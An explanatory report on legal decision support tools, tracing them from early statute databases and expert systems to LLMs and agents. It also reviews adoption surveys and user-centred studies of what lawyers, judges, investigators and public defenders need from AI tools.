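# Decision support for legal professionals: what users need and where AI legal tools fall short

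## What is legal decision support, and who uses it?

Legal decision support is software that gives information, analysis or a recommendation to someone doing legal work, who then makes the decision. Lawyers, judges, court staff and public officials use it. The oldest tools, searchable collections of statutes, date from 1960. The newest can produce a finished legal memo from a one-line question.

A simple program can help a lawyer work out whether a client still has time to sue. For example, a homeowner in England discovers cracks in her walls in February 2025 and traces them to foundations that an engineer designed badly for her in 2012. The cracks began, out of sight, in 2016. In December 2026 she asks a lawyer whether she can still sue for negligence. Under the Latent Damage Act 1986 she has six years from the damage, or three years from the day she knew (or ought to have known) enough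 to sue, whichever ends later, but no claim survives more than fifteen years after the engineer's mistake. The program can calculate that the six years ended in 2022, the three years run until February 2028 and the fifteen-year limit falls in 2027. She can therefore still sue, but only until the fifteen-year limit.

Now suppose her papers include a surveyor's letter from 2020 that mentions slight movement in one wall. If a sensible owner would have followed that up, the three years ran from 2020 to 2023, and she has probably lost her claim. Software can find the letter among hundreds of documents, fetch judgments about owners who ignored similar warnings, and even propose an answer. But a lawyer has to take responsibility for the advice, and if the engineer contests the date, a judge has to decide what a sensible owner would have done.

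### Support and automation

The legal scholars van Noortwijk and De Mulder (2022), in *The Coming of Age of Legal Technology*, sort computer programs by how complex their processing is and how much control the user has over the result. A word processor does little processing and leaves nearly everything to the user. A decision support system may do a great deal of processing but leaves the decision with the user. In what they call a programmed decision-making system, the output takes effect once the data are entered, even if nobody in the office understands the computation. Their example is government software that determines citizens' tax benefits from data on address, education, income and employment.

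Whether software supports a decision or automates it therefore depends on who decides, and has little to do with how sophisticated the software is. A crude calculator that fixes a family's benefit is automation, while a powerful language model is support if a lawyer takes apart and rewrites its draft. Support can also become automation without any change to the software, as when an official approves whatever recommendation appears on the screen.

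### The users and their decisions

Lawyers in firms advise clients and handle disputes. They decide which arguments to make, which documents the other side is entitled to see, and when to recommend a settlement. In-house lawyers, who work for a single company, more often decide whether the company should accept a contract's terms and whether to send a problem to an outside firm. Public defenders represent people accused of crimes who cannot afford a lawyer. They carry many cases at once, so they often have to decide which cases need investigation now and whether a client should accept a plea offer.

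Judges find facts, interpret the law and pass sentence, and their clerks help by checking filings, researching points of law and often drafting. Some officials write policies and rules, and need to know how a proposed rule fits the statutes in force. Others apply existing rules to individual applications. A tool that suits one of these people may be useless to another. For example, the homeowner's lawyer wants the best argument that the 2020 letter was too vague to matter, while the judge's clerk needs the best arguments on both sides.

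### From databases to agents

John Horty of the University of Pittsburgh built the first retrieval system for statutes in 1960. Users submitted a question and collected the results much later, sometimes after the computer had run overnight. Commercial databases such as Lexis and Westlaw followed, first over slow telephone lines, then on CD-ROM and finally over the internet. The user enters search terms or a case reference, and the software matches them against an index and returns a ranked list of documents. Good databases also map citations between documents in advance. Van Noortwijk and De Mulder give the example of a 1997 Dutch Supreme Court ruling on when company directors are personally liable. A full-text search for its reference number will miss any later document that records the citation only in a descriptive field outside the text, but a database that has already linked the two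 documents will show both.

Rule-based expert systems apply the law rather than just find it. A legal expert and a programmer write the law out by hand as "if A, then B" rules. The user answers questions about the facts, and the program chains the rules until it reaches a conclusion. A team at Imperial College London that included Marek Sergot and Robert Kowalski translated the British Nationality Act 1981 into a logic program and published the work in 1986. Another early system covered the Latent Damage Act, which applies to the homeowner's problem. Van Noortwijk and De Mulder built another, JURICAS, in the 1980s. Its output depended on what the user typed in, but they had programmed every possible result beforehand.

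Case-based systems start from precedents, as lawyers in common-law countries do. Kevin Ashley designed HYPO, which argued about trade secrets, for his doctorate at the University of Massachusetts Amherst in 1987. It held thirty cases, indexed by thirteen "dimensions", features that make one side's case stronger or weaker. One dimension was how often the owner of a secret had disclosed it to outsiders, since more disclosures weaken a complaint that someone stole it. The user entered the facts of a new dispute, and HYPO worked out which dimensions applied and ranked the stored cases by how closely they matched. It then cited the best precedent for one side, distinguished that precedent and cited cases for the other side, and finally gave the first side's reply. SHYSTER, which James Popple built in Australia in the early 1990s, handled several areas of Australian law, including copyright, and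 could link to a rule-based system.

Expert systems of both kinds stayed marginal in legal practice, for several reasons offered by people in the field. Expert time was expensive, so builders kept to one subject in one jurisdiction, and the cost of such a narrow product was hard to justify. Strict deduction also handles disputed facts and conflicting principles badly. The most damaging problem may be the vagueness of legal language. A program for the Latent Damage Act can ask the user when the owner ought to have known about the damage, but the lawyer wanted help answering that question. Van Noortwijk and De Mulder cite Philip Leith, who argued in 2010 that the logic of a decision tree cannot properly represent reality. These explanations are based on experience, without a count of who used the systems and who gave them up.

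Rules did prove useful in public administration, where an office may face the same question thousands of times, and in software that assembles contracts. In 2022, van Noortwijk and De Mulder judged that searching for legal sources was probably still the most widespread use of computers among practising lawyers. HYPO's clearest successor was CATO, a program that taught law students to argue from cases.

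Statistical prediction uses past rulings instead of hand-written rules. The researcher picks a question that courts answer yes or no, collects rulings on it, lists the factors that might have mattered and records which were present in each case. A correlation coefficient, a number between −1 and +1, measures how strongly each factor goes with the outcome, and the weighted factors give a prediction for a new case. To test the method, the researcher predicts each known case from all the others. In a 1998 Dutch study of custody and access disputes, this kind of method predicted up to 96% of cases correctly, which was 20 to 40 percentage points better than the base rate alone. That figure somewhat overstates how useful the method is to a lawyer, who has only the raw dispute to work from. The factors in the study come from written judgments, and a judge who has already decided a case tends to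 describe the facts that support the decision. A model of past rulings also can't determine when a court ought to depart from them, which is one reason van Noortwijk and De Mulder oppose handing over legal decisions to computers.

Some American criminal courts consult risk scores, which use similar arithmetic. Each score is calculated from facts about a defendant, such as age and earlier arrests, and estimates the chance of a new arrest or a missed court date as a number or a band, such as "high". The judge still decides bail or the sentence.

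Document classifiers help lawyers sort large collections of documents. In a large lawsuit, each side may have to search hundreds of thousands of emails for those that bear on the dispute. In technology-assisted review (TAR), lawyers label a sample of documents as relevant or not, and the software learns which patterns of words separate the two groups and then sorts the rest. Its performance is measured by recall, the share of the relevant documents that it finds, and precision, the share of the documents it flags that are relevant. Suppose 10,000 emails include 500 relevant ones, and the software flags 600, of which 400 are relevant. Recall is then 400 out of 500, or 80%, and precision is 400 out of 600, or about 67%. Lawyers can raise recall by flagging more documents, but they then have to read more irrelevant ones. These rates can be measured because the set of emails is finite. Williams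 (2026) points out in *From Process to Evidence* that a newly written memo is different because it is a single piece of writing, with no fixed total to count against.

A large language model (LLM) is an AI model that has learned from large amounts of text to generate text in reply to a prompt. It can summarise the surveyor's letter, draft the claim or explain the Latent Damage Act in plain words. On its own, an LLM does not look anything up. It produces text that its training makes likely, which may include a case that never existed. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) first searches a collection of statutes and judgments for passages relevant to the user's question, then adds them to the prompt and has the LLM write an answer from them, usually with citations the user can open. The search may still miss the decisive case, and the LLM may misstate a passage that the search found.

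An agent performs several such operations in sequence. Warren (2026), in *Agentic AI following GenAI's growth trajectory in legal*, describes systems that research a regulation, draft a document from the findings, identify pitfalls in the draft and revise it, pausing for human guidance only where the user wants it. In the homeowner's case, an agent might go through the whole file, find the 2020 letter, compute the dates on both assumptions, research the case law and write a memo. A lawyer using a chatbot sees each answer before asking the next question, whereas an agent's mistake in the second step can affect everything that follows before anyone looks. One American lawyer told Warren's colleagues that agents remove oversight "a step too far".

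### How many lawyers use generative AI

Surveys usually cover "generative AI", the wider class of systems that produce new content, which includes LLMs. Williams, like many others, quotes figures of 14% of legal professionals in 2024, 26% in 2025 and roughly 40% organisation-wide in 2026. The first two are shares of legal organisations that were actively using the technology, according to *Thomson Reuters Survey* (2025) from the legal technology site LawSites. The 40%, from Thomson Reuters' *2026 AI in Professional Services Report* (2026), does not belong to the same series because it covers tax firms, corporate risk departments and government offices as well as lawyers. The figure for that mixed group a year earlier was 22%.

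The correction changes the picture less than one might expect. In the same survey, 41% of law firm respondents and 47% of those in corporate legal departments said their organisations used generative AI. Warren, who works for the company's research institute, gives the cleanest comparison: 14% of law firms and legal departments had an organisation-wide tool at the start of 2024, and 43% had one two years later. Both numbers are probably too high, because Thomson Reuters sells AI tools to lawyers, drew the 1,514 respondents from its own lists and kept only people familiar with AI. It ran the survey in October and November 2025, so the "2026" figures are already a year old.

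Newer surveys define AI adoption differently, so their results vary widely. Best Lawyers, which publishes rankings of firms, asked whether firms had *fully* implemented generative AI across several practice areas. *Full Generative AI Rollout More Than Doubles at US Law Firms* (Blake, 2026) reported in November 2026 that 28% of American firms with at least 20 lawyers said yes, up from 11% a year earlier. Among firms with 150 or more lawyers, 56% said yes. In a 2025 survey of nearly 600 firms, 80% said they were "using or exploring" generative AI, though most of that was pilot projects, according to Law360's *Law Firms Embrace AI, But Full Deployment Remains Rare*.

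Individual lawyers have taken up generative AI faster than their firms have formally adopted it. In 2024, 27% of the legal professionals who answered an industry survey used general-purpose tools for work, and a year later the share had more than doubled, according to LawSites' *AI Adoption Among Legal Professionals Has More Than Doubled in a Year* (2026). Among in-house teams in the United States, 86% use AI for legal work, up from 52% in 2025 and 23% in 2024, but only 37% use it extensively, according to Everlaw's *In-House Innovation Report* (2026). LexisNexis' *Scaling up* reports the highest figure, 94% of 543 British legal professionals in mid-2026. Everlaw and LexisNexis both sell legal software. In a survey of law school alumni, only about half of a young cohort used AI *regularly* (Mach, *New survey finds just over half of lawyers who graduated in 2022*, 2026). Most lawyers in these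 countries have probably now used generative AI for some part of their work, but outside the largest firms, only a minority of firms seem to have built it into most of their practice.

Lawyers in small practices use AI less than those in large firms. In 2024, the American Bar Association found that 46% of lawyers in firms of 100 or more used AI, compared with 18% of solo practitioners, the ABA Journal reported. The gap in preparation is wider. Blake reports that 95% of firms with 150 or more lawyers have clear policies for AI in client matters, compared with 26% of solo practitioners. Legal aid offices seem to have adopted AI quickly. Williams cites a 2024 Illinois survey in which 90% of legal aid professionals reported little or no AI use, and a separate survey a year later in which 74% reported some. More than 60% of the 112 federal judges who answered a recent survey use at least one AI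 tool.

The tools lawyers use also vary. In the Thomson Reuters survey, 55% of law firm respondents used public tools such as ChatGPT and only 35% used paid products made for their industry, so many of them may be asking legal questions of a system with no legal database. *AI in the legal profession* (Black, 2026) reports that research is nonetheless the most common use, at 80%, followed by document review at 74% and summaries at 73%. Only 16% of law firms and 18% of corporate legal departments in the Thomson Reuters survey used AI agents, and 35% of law firms had no plans to. Warren compares this with the position of generative AI in early 2024, whose organisation-wide use had tripled two years later.

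## How do researchers find out what legal users need?

To find out what legal software should do, researchers carry out a user-centred analysis, in which they study users' work, aims and limits and derive requirements from what they learn. Each requirement describes what the system must do, or how well it must do it, precisely enough to test. Adoption figures alone do not show what users need, since a lawyer may open ChatGPT every day only because the firm has bought nothing better.

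### The design cycle

The usual framework for this work is ISO 9241-210, an international standard for human-centred design. After planning the project, a team that follows the standard describes the context of use, specifies the users' requirements, designs something to meet them and evaluates the design against them.

The context of use covers the users, their goals and tasks, their resources and their work environment. For a judge's clerk, it might include a court database, a hearing on Thursday and a ban on sending case files to outside companies. The design can be anything from a paper sketch to a working program, and the evaluation often consists of watching users attempt real tasks with it. If the design falls short, the team returns to the earlier activity that went wrong. For example, the team needs to improve the layout if clerks can't find the search button, but it has probably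 misunderstood their job if they find everything easily and still go back to the old database.

*Building Applications with Purpose* (Wehnert, 2025) takes a legal search engine called TENJI through the cycle. Its developers learned from interviews that German search engines rank legal documents poorly, and that a better ranking would consider how often other documents cite a provision or case and whether it has a well-known name. Law students who tried the first prototype needed to open the original statutes and cases. Law researchers wanted to know why each result had appeared, so they could be sure they had found every relevant document.

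The developers turned these findings into two requirements. Users must be able to recognise the most relevant legal provision on the first page of results and see why the engine returned a result. The developers chose a simple keyword search that also matches other grammatical forms of a word, ranked the results by citation count and let users follow citations between documents. For the second version, they had law students solve exam questions with TENJI and compared them with students who used standard digital materials.

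The requirement about the most relevant provision is easy to test, because an expert can name the right provision for each question in advance. The one about explanations doesn't fully give the law researchers what they wanted, because knowing why ten results appeared doesn't help a user identify an eleventh that the search missed. With keywords, the user can at least guess which synonyms to try next. A system that searches by meaning might find more documents but make its choices harder to follow, and Wehnert accepts that developers and users have to weigh explainability against performance. Ranking by citations can place important new judgments too low, because a judgment may change the law before anyone has had time to cite it.

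### From a remark to a test

A functional requirement is something a system must do, such as search the statutes of three countries at once. A quality requirement specifies how well the system must do it, such as how accurately, quickly or securely. Users rarely describe their needs in either form, so someone has to translate what they say into requirements.

In an invented example, a judge's clerk tells an interviewer, "I lose half of every Monday checking whether the cases in the briefs are still good law." Briefs are the written arguments that each side files, and a case stops being good law when a later court reverses or overrules it. The interviewer then sits beside the clerk for a Monday morning and sees that reading the briefs takes little time. The clerk looks up each citation by hand, opens every later judgment that might undermine the case and reads until they find the decisive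 sentence. From the interview alone, the interviewer could easily have concluded that the clerk wants summaries of the briefs.

The functional requirement could then read: "For every case that a brief cites, the system shall show whether a later court has reversed or overruled it, and shall link to the passage in which that court did so." The quality requirement could read: "The system shall flag at least 95% of the cited cases that a later court has reversed or overruled, and at least 90% of its flags shall be correct." The 95% is the minimum recall and the 90% is the minimum precision. Without a minimum precision, a system that flagged every cited case would pass.

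For the test, two law librarians go through old briefs by hand until they have found 60 citations to cases that are no longer good law. Suppose the system must flag all 60. A system that catches 95% of such citations would pass about 5% of the time (0.95 to the power of 60), so a pass is good evidence that the true rate is higher. But a good system that catches 98% would pass only about 30% of the time. If the librarians collect 300 citations and allow up to eight misses, the 95% system passes about 3% of the time and the 98% system about 85%. The number in the requirement therefore determines how much work the librarians have to do. They would also check a sample of the system's flags to see whether nine in ten are right.

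A system could meet both requirements and still not help the clerk. If the judge blames the clerk for any bad citation, the clerk may keep checking everything by hand, and Monday morning's work will take as long as before. An evaluation should therefore also include the clerk's ordinary work.

### Ways of gathering needs

Interviews are the most common starting point, usually "semi-structured" ones, in which the researcher prepares the main questions and improvises the rest. They are good for finding out why people work as they do, but poor at capturing what experts no longer notice about their own work. This matters in law because legal texts are full of tacit concepts and intentional ambiguities, as Fürst, El-Assady and colleagues point out in *Challenges and Opportunities for Visual Analytics in Jurisprudence*. For example, a lawyer may recognise a deliberately vague clause at once without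 being able to explain how.

In a focus group, several users discuss their work together, and their disagreements can reveal differences that no single interview would. But a junior lawyer is unlikely to admit to poor practices, such as leaving footnotes unchecked, in front of a partner.

Surveys can reach many more people and are the only one of these methods designed to estimate how common a need is. But the researcher has to know in advance what to ask and can't follow up on an odd answer, and many people don't reply. Researchers on Lynx, a project to build a multilingual system for complying with regulations, contacted 120 organisations for their *Functional requirements analysis report* and received 15 responses to a 24-question survey. They had defined five kinds of user, from consultancies to public agencies, so they received about three responses per kind on average. They also ran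 focus groups and six interviews.

Who receives a survey matters as much as how many people answer it. ALTAML (2025), a Slovak research project, sent its questionnaire to customers of the legal publisher Wolters Kluwer, which left out lawyers who chose a competitor or no system. The researchers also discarded answers they considered meaningless, such as "I use the legal system because I pay for it". That answer may be the most useful to a designer, since it comes from a customer who gave no other reason to use the product.

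Design teams often summarise what they learn as personas, which are invented users with typical jobs and tasks. The developers of Lynx gave each persona a set of workflows that their platform would provide, and made prioritised lists of functions, including file uploads and navigation within documents. Personas keep developers from designing for themselves, but developers can't use them to discover unmet needs if the personas only do tasks that the platform already covers.

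Observation shows researchers what people do, which may differ from what they say they do. A researcher in a law office may see a paralegal copy results into a spreadsheet because the official system can't sort them, a step the paralegal might not think to mention. But legal work is hard to observe because lawyers owe their clients confidentiality, judges deliberate in private, and a difficult decision may take months. Usage logs are easier to collect, but they record clicks without the reasons for them.

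Showing users a prototype gives them something specific to react to. *The Explanation Dialogues* used a questionnaire and follow-up interviews to get legal experts' reactions to explanations of an AI system's output in a case about credit. The experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information. If they had only been asked whether AI decisions should come with explanations, most would presumably have said yes, and the researchers would not have learned about these problems. The drawback of prototypes is that users comment on what they are shown and seldom say that they need something else entirely.

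In joint design, users help create the tool. *User Experience Design* (2016), a report on the open legal information platform openlaws.eu, describes how the platform's team presented mock-ups and a first prototype and collected ideas at two community events, a "Code Camp" and a workshop on open-source software. The platform was for both developers and ordinary users, but the events' titles suggest that developers were more likely to attend.

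Statutes, court rules and official guidance are useful sources because they don't depend on anyone's memory or willingness to take part in research. Professional conduct rules like New York's imply requirements that a busy lawyer might not mention. But a team that read only the rules would design for the office as it is supposed to run, and would miss informal tools such as a paralegal's spreadsheet.

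### The ManyLaws project

The ManyLaws project used several of these methods on the same problem. Comparing laws across the European Union means searching separate national databases, mostly in the national language. The EU paid for ManyLaws from October 2018 to March 2021 to build a platform that would apply text mining to EU, Austrian and Greek legislation, according to the Universität für Weiterbildung Krems, the Austrian university where Shefali Virkar led the work. The partners also planned to test the platform in at least two legislative procedures of the Greek and Austrian parliaments.

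The researchers first interviewed five typical users and held focus groups with Greek lawyers. From these they identified six groups of users: citizens, scientists, legal professionals, business people, public servants and third-sector organisations such as charities. Virkar and others published a typology of users in 2020. Separating the groups matters because they can want different things from the same statute. A citizen may need a plain summary, while a lawyer needs the exact wording in force on a particular day.

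Early in 2019, the team also circulated an online questionnaire in Austria and Greece through mailing lists, social media and word of mouth. It received 67 responses, 71% of them from public servants. Respondents rated services the team had already proposed. Legal information in English as well as the national language was the most popular, with 74% rating it important or crucial. About 77% thought decision support for legal procedures would be at least useful. Respondents were about evenly divided on linking laws to news and social media posts, with an analysis of public sentiment. Accuracy ranked first among the quality requirements, and 60% called it crucial.

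Respondents' stated wishes also differed from their habits. About half rated a parallel search of several countries' laws as important or crucial, yet 73% said they rarely used sources of law from other EU countries. They may have rarely looked because it was so difficult, and would do it more with a better tool. But rating a feature highly takes no effort, so the ratings may overstate the need. Asking "When did you last need another country's law, and what did you do?" would have given the researchers better grounds for choosing between these explanations.

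The researchers then interviewed officials who design public policy, because earlier research on the demand for legal information had mostly studied lawyers. They asked 13 public administrators in Greece and 7 in Austria which sources they used, how they searched, and what other functions would help them make policy. An official drafting a rule on packaging waste, for example, might want to see which existing provisions it would affect and how other countries had implemented the same EU directive. The team used the interviews to determine what information the platform should hold, what processing it should do and what technology it would need. *A user-centred analysis of decision support requirements in legal informatics* (Virkar, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2022), published in *Government Information Quarterly*, is the project's fullest treatment of the subject.

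The finished platform could search many countries' legislation, compare laws automatically and identify several kinds of relation between them. In *Architecture and Evaluation of an Advanced Legal Information Platform*, Alexopoulos, Loukis and Virkar (2023) evaluated it with an extended version of the Technology Acceptance Model. In that model, users rate a system's usefulness and ease of use, on the theory that these ratings predict whether they will adopt it. Users rated the platform favourably and thought it made their legal work more productive. *Evaluating Second Generation Cross-Country Open Legal Data Infrastructures Using Value Models* describes a more detailed method, which uses ratings to estimate several kinds of value and how they affect one another. A team can then see which improvement is likely to raise the overall value most.

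Both evaluations measure opinions, but not how long lawyers took to find the right law or how often the platform missed it. TENJI's exam questions are a better model for this, because students who use the tool and students who don't can be marked on the same questions.

### What language models have changed

The 2022 analysis appeared a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. ManyLaws needed special software to translate search terms and match related laws. Today an official can paste a Greek and an Austrian statute into an LLM and ask for a comparison in English.

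Most of the 2019 respondents said they would use foreign-language law only if they had an official translation or were comfortable in the language themselves. They also preferred parliamentary and other official sources. An LLM's fluent translation would seem to meet their wish for legal information in more than one language, but it isn't official, and users who can't read the original can't easily check it.

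Older lists of requirements were also written with different errors in mind. A search platform may return the wrong statute, but it shows that statute's real text, whereas an LLM can misstate even the right statute. A requirement for "accuracy" therefore has to specify whether each statement must follow from the passage it cites and how much relevant law the answer may leave out. Testers also have to repeat each question before they can rely on the result, because an LLM can give different answers to the same question.

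Users have also changed. Most of the administrators interviewed for ManyLaws had probably never seen software write a legal memo, but many lawyers now use such software every week. Researchers can ask them about a recent task instead of a hypothetical tool, and several teams have since asked lawyers and judges about LLM-based systems.

### A full analysis: criminal investigators in Britain

The most complete recent analysis comes from just outside legal practice. For *Towards User-Centred Design of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Law Enforcement*, Nowack, Alrajeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed twelve criminal investigators at a British law enforcement agency for which the researchers were developing an AI system. The investigators came from three teams, identified by a senior manager, that worked on the same type of crime. For security reasons, the researchers could not record the interviews,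 so one asked the questions and another took notes.

Two researchers, one from software engineering and one from forensic psychology, then independently extracted requirements from the notes. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement), was between 0.42 and 0.52 for the first three interviews and between 0.62 and 0.86 for the rest, after they had settled on common terms. A different pair of researchers might therefore have produced a somewhat different list, especially from the early notes. After removing duplicates and anything outside the project's agreed scope, they had 827 requirements, roughly 75 for each set of notes.

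The investigators mainly needed to cope with an "enormous" volume of data while doing less by hand, partly because the material can be distressing. Existing tools produced too many false positives. The functional requirements are confidential, but Nowack and colleagues published the quality requirements: scalability, accuracy, justification, trustworthiness and adaptability. The investigators wanted results quickly, though one would accept a slower system if it was more accurate. For that investigator, accuracy meant "understanding context like a human can". They wanted a short report to justify each output, perhaps with a confidence score, and one preferred a tool that indicated when an output was uncertain. The system also had to keep up with new criminal methods and changes in government guidance. However, the notes from two interviews recorded ease of use as the most important quality.

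Nowack and colleagues also specified what people must do, which many requirements lists leave out. Investigators have to assess input that the AI may misread, update the categories it predicts, check its output and keep the option of deciding by hand. Data scientists have to monitor its performance, at intervals that investigators suggested should be between a month and a year. These duties add to the work of using the system. The investigators said they were happy to explain their corrections so that the tool could learn from them, but they had also complained of being short of time. Nowack and colleagues cite an experiment by Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan in which people who gave feedback to an AI system trusted it less than those who gave none, whether or not its accuracy had changed.

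One design decision shows how requirements can conflict. To avoid missing a crime, the developers trained several models for each category. If a flag from any one of them is enough, the system will miss fewer crimes but will probably raise more false alarms, which was the investigators' complaint about their existing tools. The developers refer to "accuracy" but give no figure for either kind of error, so readers can't tell how they balanced the two. The conclusion that such a system is very unlikely ever to be fully automated also goes further than the evidence supports. Twelve investigators can reliably say that they want to keep the final decision, but their predictions about what AI will be able to do are much less reliable.

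### Small samples and unseen tools

Twelve interviews will usually uncover the common needs, but they are too few to measure how common each one is. If interviewees are chosen independently at random and mention every need they have, there is a 97% chance that at least one of the twelve will mention a need shared by a quarter of all users. For a need shared by one user in ten, the chance falls to 72%. The ManyLaws questionnaire could estimate these proportions only a little better. Even with a random sample, 67 responses leave a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way on a result near 50%.

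The samples aren't random, because people who volunteer for a study of legal technology are likely to be more interested in it, or more annoyed by it, than their colleagues. A public defender too overworked for an interview may need the technology most. Adding more volunteers of the same kind makes the result more precise but not more representative, so it is usually better to recruit the kinds of people who are missing, such as those who tried a tool and gave it up.

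Users who have never seen a kind of tool also tend to ask for a faster version of what they have. A clerk who checks citations by hand will ask for quicker checking, and may not think of software that rereads every brief overnight and reports when a cited case is no longer good law. Researchers can address this by describing possible futures to users. Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Make It Sound Like a Lawyer Wrote It*, use scenarios of how generative AI might affect the resolution of legal conflicts, since its effects depend on how professionals and citizens use it. Scenarios draw out hopes and fears that a list of features would not, but the responses are still predictions by people who haven't used the tool. One of the British investigators told the interviewers that he "would have to have used the tool himself to have faith in it". Interviews about a new kind of tool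 may therefore be most informative after people have used it for a month.

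## What do lawyers need from these tools?

Four studies describe what lawyers want from AI tools. They cover 22 legal professionals in several countries, 17 people who have worked in public defence in the United States, 102 Slovak customers of a legal publisher, and 24 people who build or use legal AI, mostly in German-speaking countries. None of the samples is random, but the participants have very different budgets and clients, so a need that appears in several studies is probably widespread.

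### Reading and drafting

*Interface Design to Support Legal Reading and Writing* (Swoopes, Gu and Glassman, 2025) reports interviews with 22 people who had worked in law for an average of 16.5 years, including in-house lawyers, associates and law professors. Twenty had used a general assistant such as ChatGPT. Fifteen skimmed long documents often or very often, although one called skimming "an invitation to [make] mistakes". Seventeen regularly compared their own drafts with earlier documents.

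Much of lawyers' reading consists of looking for a few important sentences in a very long text. Many search for a word and read around each match. Four let an AI tool summarise a document before they read it, while three did so only afterwards, to check their understanding. Ten drafted with generative AI and then revised the result by hand, but one said revising could take as long as writing from scratch.

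The interviewers then demonstrated three prototypes that highlight or rearrange existing text and never write anything new. GP-TSM shows a whole document but fades the less important words to a paler grey, so that the dark words still form grammatical sentences. In the contract clause "The supplier shall deliver the goods by 1 March, unless the buyer agrees otherwise in writing," it might leave everything up to "1 March" in black and fade the rest. AbstractExplorer lines up sentences that serve the same purpose in many documents. CorpusStudio shows a writer up to fifty similar sentences from earlier documents and prevents the writer from copying them.

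Fourteen participants compared the grey text with an AI-written summary, and ten preferred the grey text. One explained that with a summary, "I don't know what got left out", whereas the grey text is still there to check. Another would trust the prototype with a contract more than they would trust Harvey, a commercial legal assistant. The four who preferred summaries wanted an interpretation or a cleaner page, and one of them couldn't stop reading the grey text.

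Nine participants worried that even faded text would make them miss something, such as "at least" or the difference between "must" and "may". One called the prototype "totally useless" because a lawyer has to read every word, yet was also among the four who preferred summaries, which leave out far more. These views may be compatible, because the participant valued a summary as something like a conversation with a colleague but seems to have judged the faded text as a substitute for reading.

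The ten-to-four result is weak evidence that lawyers would work better with grey text. The demonstrations used academic papers instead of legal documents, and only the first participant used the prototypes directly. The researchers had helped build all three prototypes, so some interviewees may have been polite in their answers. Nobody measured whether readers of grey text missed fewer clauses than readers of summaries.

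Participants liked AbstractExplorer for long or badly organised contracts. A lawyer could line up dozens of arbitration clauses and spot the one with unusual wording. CorpusStudio suited them less because it bans copying, a rule that came from academic writing, where borrowing is plagiarism. Lawyers usually start from a template and are expected to borrow from it.

Many participants would not let AI write the final version of a document or send it without human review. They also wanted to keep strategy and client relationships for themselves. A few would let AI do any task as long as a person supervised, and one thought lawyers owe it to their clients to use AI.

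### Public defenders

Public defenders' most urgent need is time. Some in Utah have had as many as 525 misdemeanour cases each, and some in Louisiana have had 1,000 clients. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice* (Cheong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is based on interviews with 16 current or former public defenders and one investigator between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers wrote personally to more than 150 lawyers, but few replied, and only one public defender office arranged interviews. Six of the 17 participants were law professors, although most of them still supervise students in defender offices. The busiest defenders are therefore probably missing from the sample.

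Sixteen of the 17 participants wanted AI to help them make sense of evidence. Police body cameras and recorded phone calls produce many hours of material, and a defender can't know in advance which minutes matter. Participants wanted transcripts, because they read faster than they listen, and summaries to help them decide what to open. Eight wanted software to find a particular moment, such as when an officer reads a suspect their rights. Five wanted it to remove duplicates or piece records together, and one of them had a case with more than 100,000 records. Three already used commercial tools for this kind of work, and one said a tool had saved two hours by showing where to fast-forward.

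They saw a smaller role for AI in research and writing. Many said these tasks take little of their time, and they usually adapt old motions (written requests to the court) from their own office. Eight would use AI to get oriented in an unfamiliar subject. Four used it, or were open to using it, to reword messages for clients, for example at a sixth-grade reading level. One complained that clients now arrive with advice from ChatGPT, which their lawyers have to talk them out of.

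Participants were most reluctant to hand over defence strategy, courtroom argument and conversations with clients. Strategy depends on what the client wants and on how local judges and prosecutors behave, which published opinions don't fully reveal. In court, a lawyer can't stop mid-argument to check an answer. Clients also have to trust someone before they will talk about painful subjects. One participant described a client who had grown up with a violent father. A judge who knows this can impose a sentence in the range of three to five years instead of five to ten. For clients' wider problems, such as housing and addiction, participants wanted more social workers.

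Tight budgets limit even the uses lawyers welcome. One participant's office needs county approval for each purchase, and a private lawyer who takes public defence cases couldn't afford Westlaw, let alone an AI service. Some offices allow only approved products. Nine participants also found current AI output unhelpful or unreliable. About 59% had never used AI professionally, but these obstacles make that figure a poor measure of whether they wanted to.

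### Two studies close to the industry

The legal publisher Wolters Kluwer Slovensko ran the Slovak survey on its own customers. Its *Summary of the Survey of End Users of Legal Texts* covers 102 lawyers, in-house counsel, public officials and court employees. They wanted search results they could use immediately, without further checking, and short summaries of judgments with keywords above them. Several asked for a tool to predict the outcome of a dispute. The survey summary gives no count for any of these wishes, and it recommends only products that a legal publisher could sell. The wish for quick, current results is still credible, because the other studies found it too.

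The Munich study, Thiess's *Expanding and Refining a Knowledge Base of Legal AI Use Cases* (2024), is a bachelor's thesis from the Technical University of Munich. Thiess interviewed 15 providers of legal AI and nine users, seven of them practising lawyers. The thesis names no sponsor, but most of its interviewees sell the tools, and at least one user was a customer of a provider in the sample. Thiess kept the two groups separate, and they didn't always agree. For example, 12 providers offered their tool as a website and only three as an add-in for Microsoft Word, while two users wanted to work in Word, one of them because the firm's templates were there.

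Four of the nine users valued ready-made prompts, because lawyers dislike writing their own. Four said their tool had not fully met their expectations, and some users had expected it to deliver finished work. Two providers blamed slow sales on hourly billing, since a lawyer who finishes sooner bills fewer hours. A company that pays its in-house lawyers a salary, by contrast, benefits when they finish sooner.

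### The needs that recur

Lawyers need the law for the jurisdiction and date that apply to their case. The homeowner's lawyer in England can't use an answer based on American time limits. Participants in the Harvard interviews complained of outdated interpretations, and the Slovak respondents asked for current information. When one public defender asked ChatGPT for a section of Washington State's code, it gave the wrong one at first. Williams reports that a New York judge called "jurisdictional slippage" a major problem in AI-generated filings, which may, for example, ignore the appeals court whose rulings bind the judge. A tool could reduce this risk by making the user choose a court and a date and displaying both beside every result.

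They also need a link to the exact passage that supports each statement. One participant in Swoopes and colleagues' study made this a condition for adopting a tool, and five of the providers in Thiess's study used retrieval-augmented generation, in one case because lawyers want to see where an answer comes from. A public defender who had used the AI features of Westlaw and Lexis found that these features often cited real cases that did not support the stated rule. Lawyers discover this only by reading the case, so a link to a whole judgment may not help much, and the link should open at the relevant paragraph.

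New tools have to fit the software and documents that lawyers already use. Participants in the Harvard interviews asked for add-ins to Word, Adobe Reader and email, and more than half worked from templates or earlier documents. Public defenders also reuse old motions. In Munich, providers complained that law firms' case management programs were hard to connect to other software. One user's firm wanted its document archive to feed the AI tool automatically.

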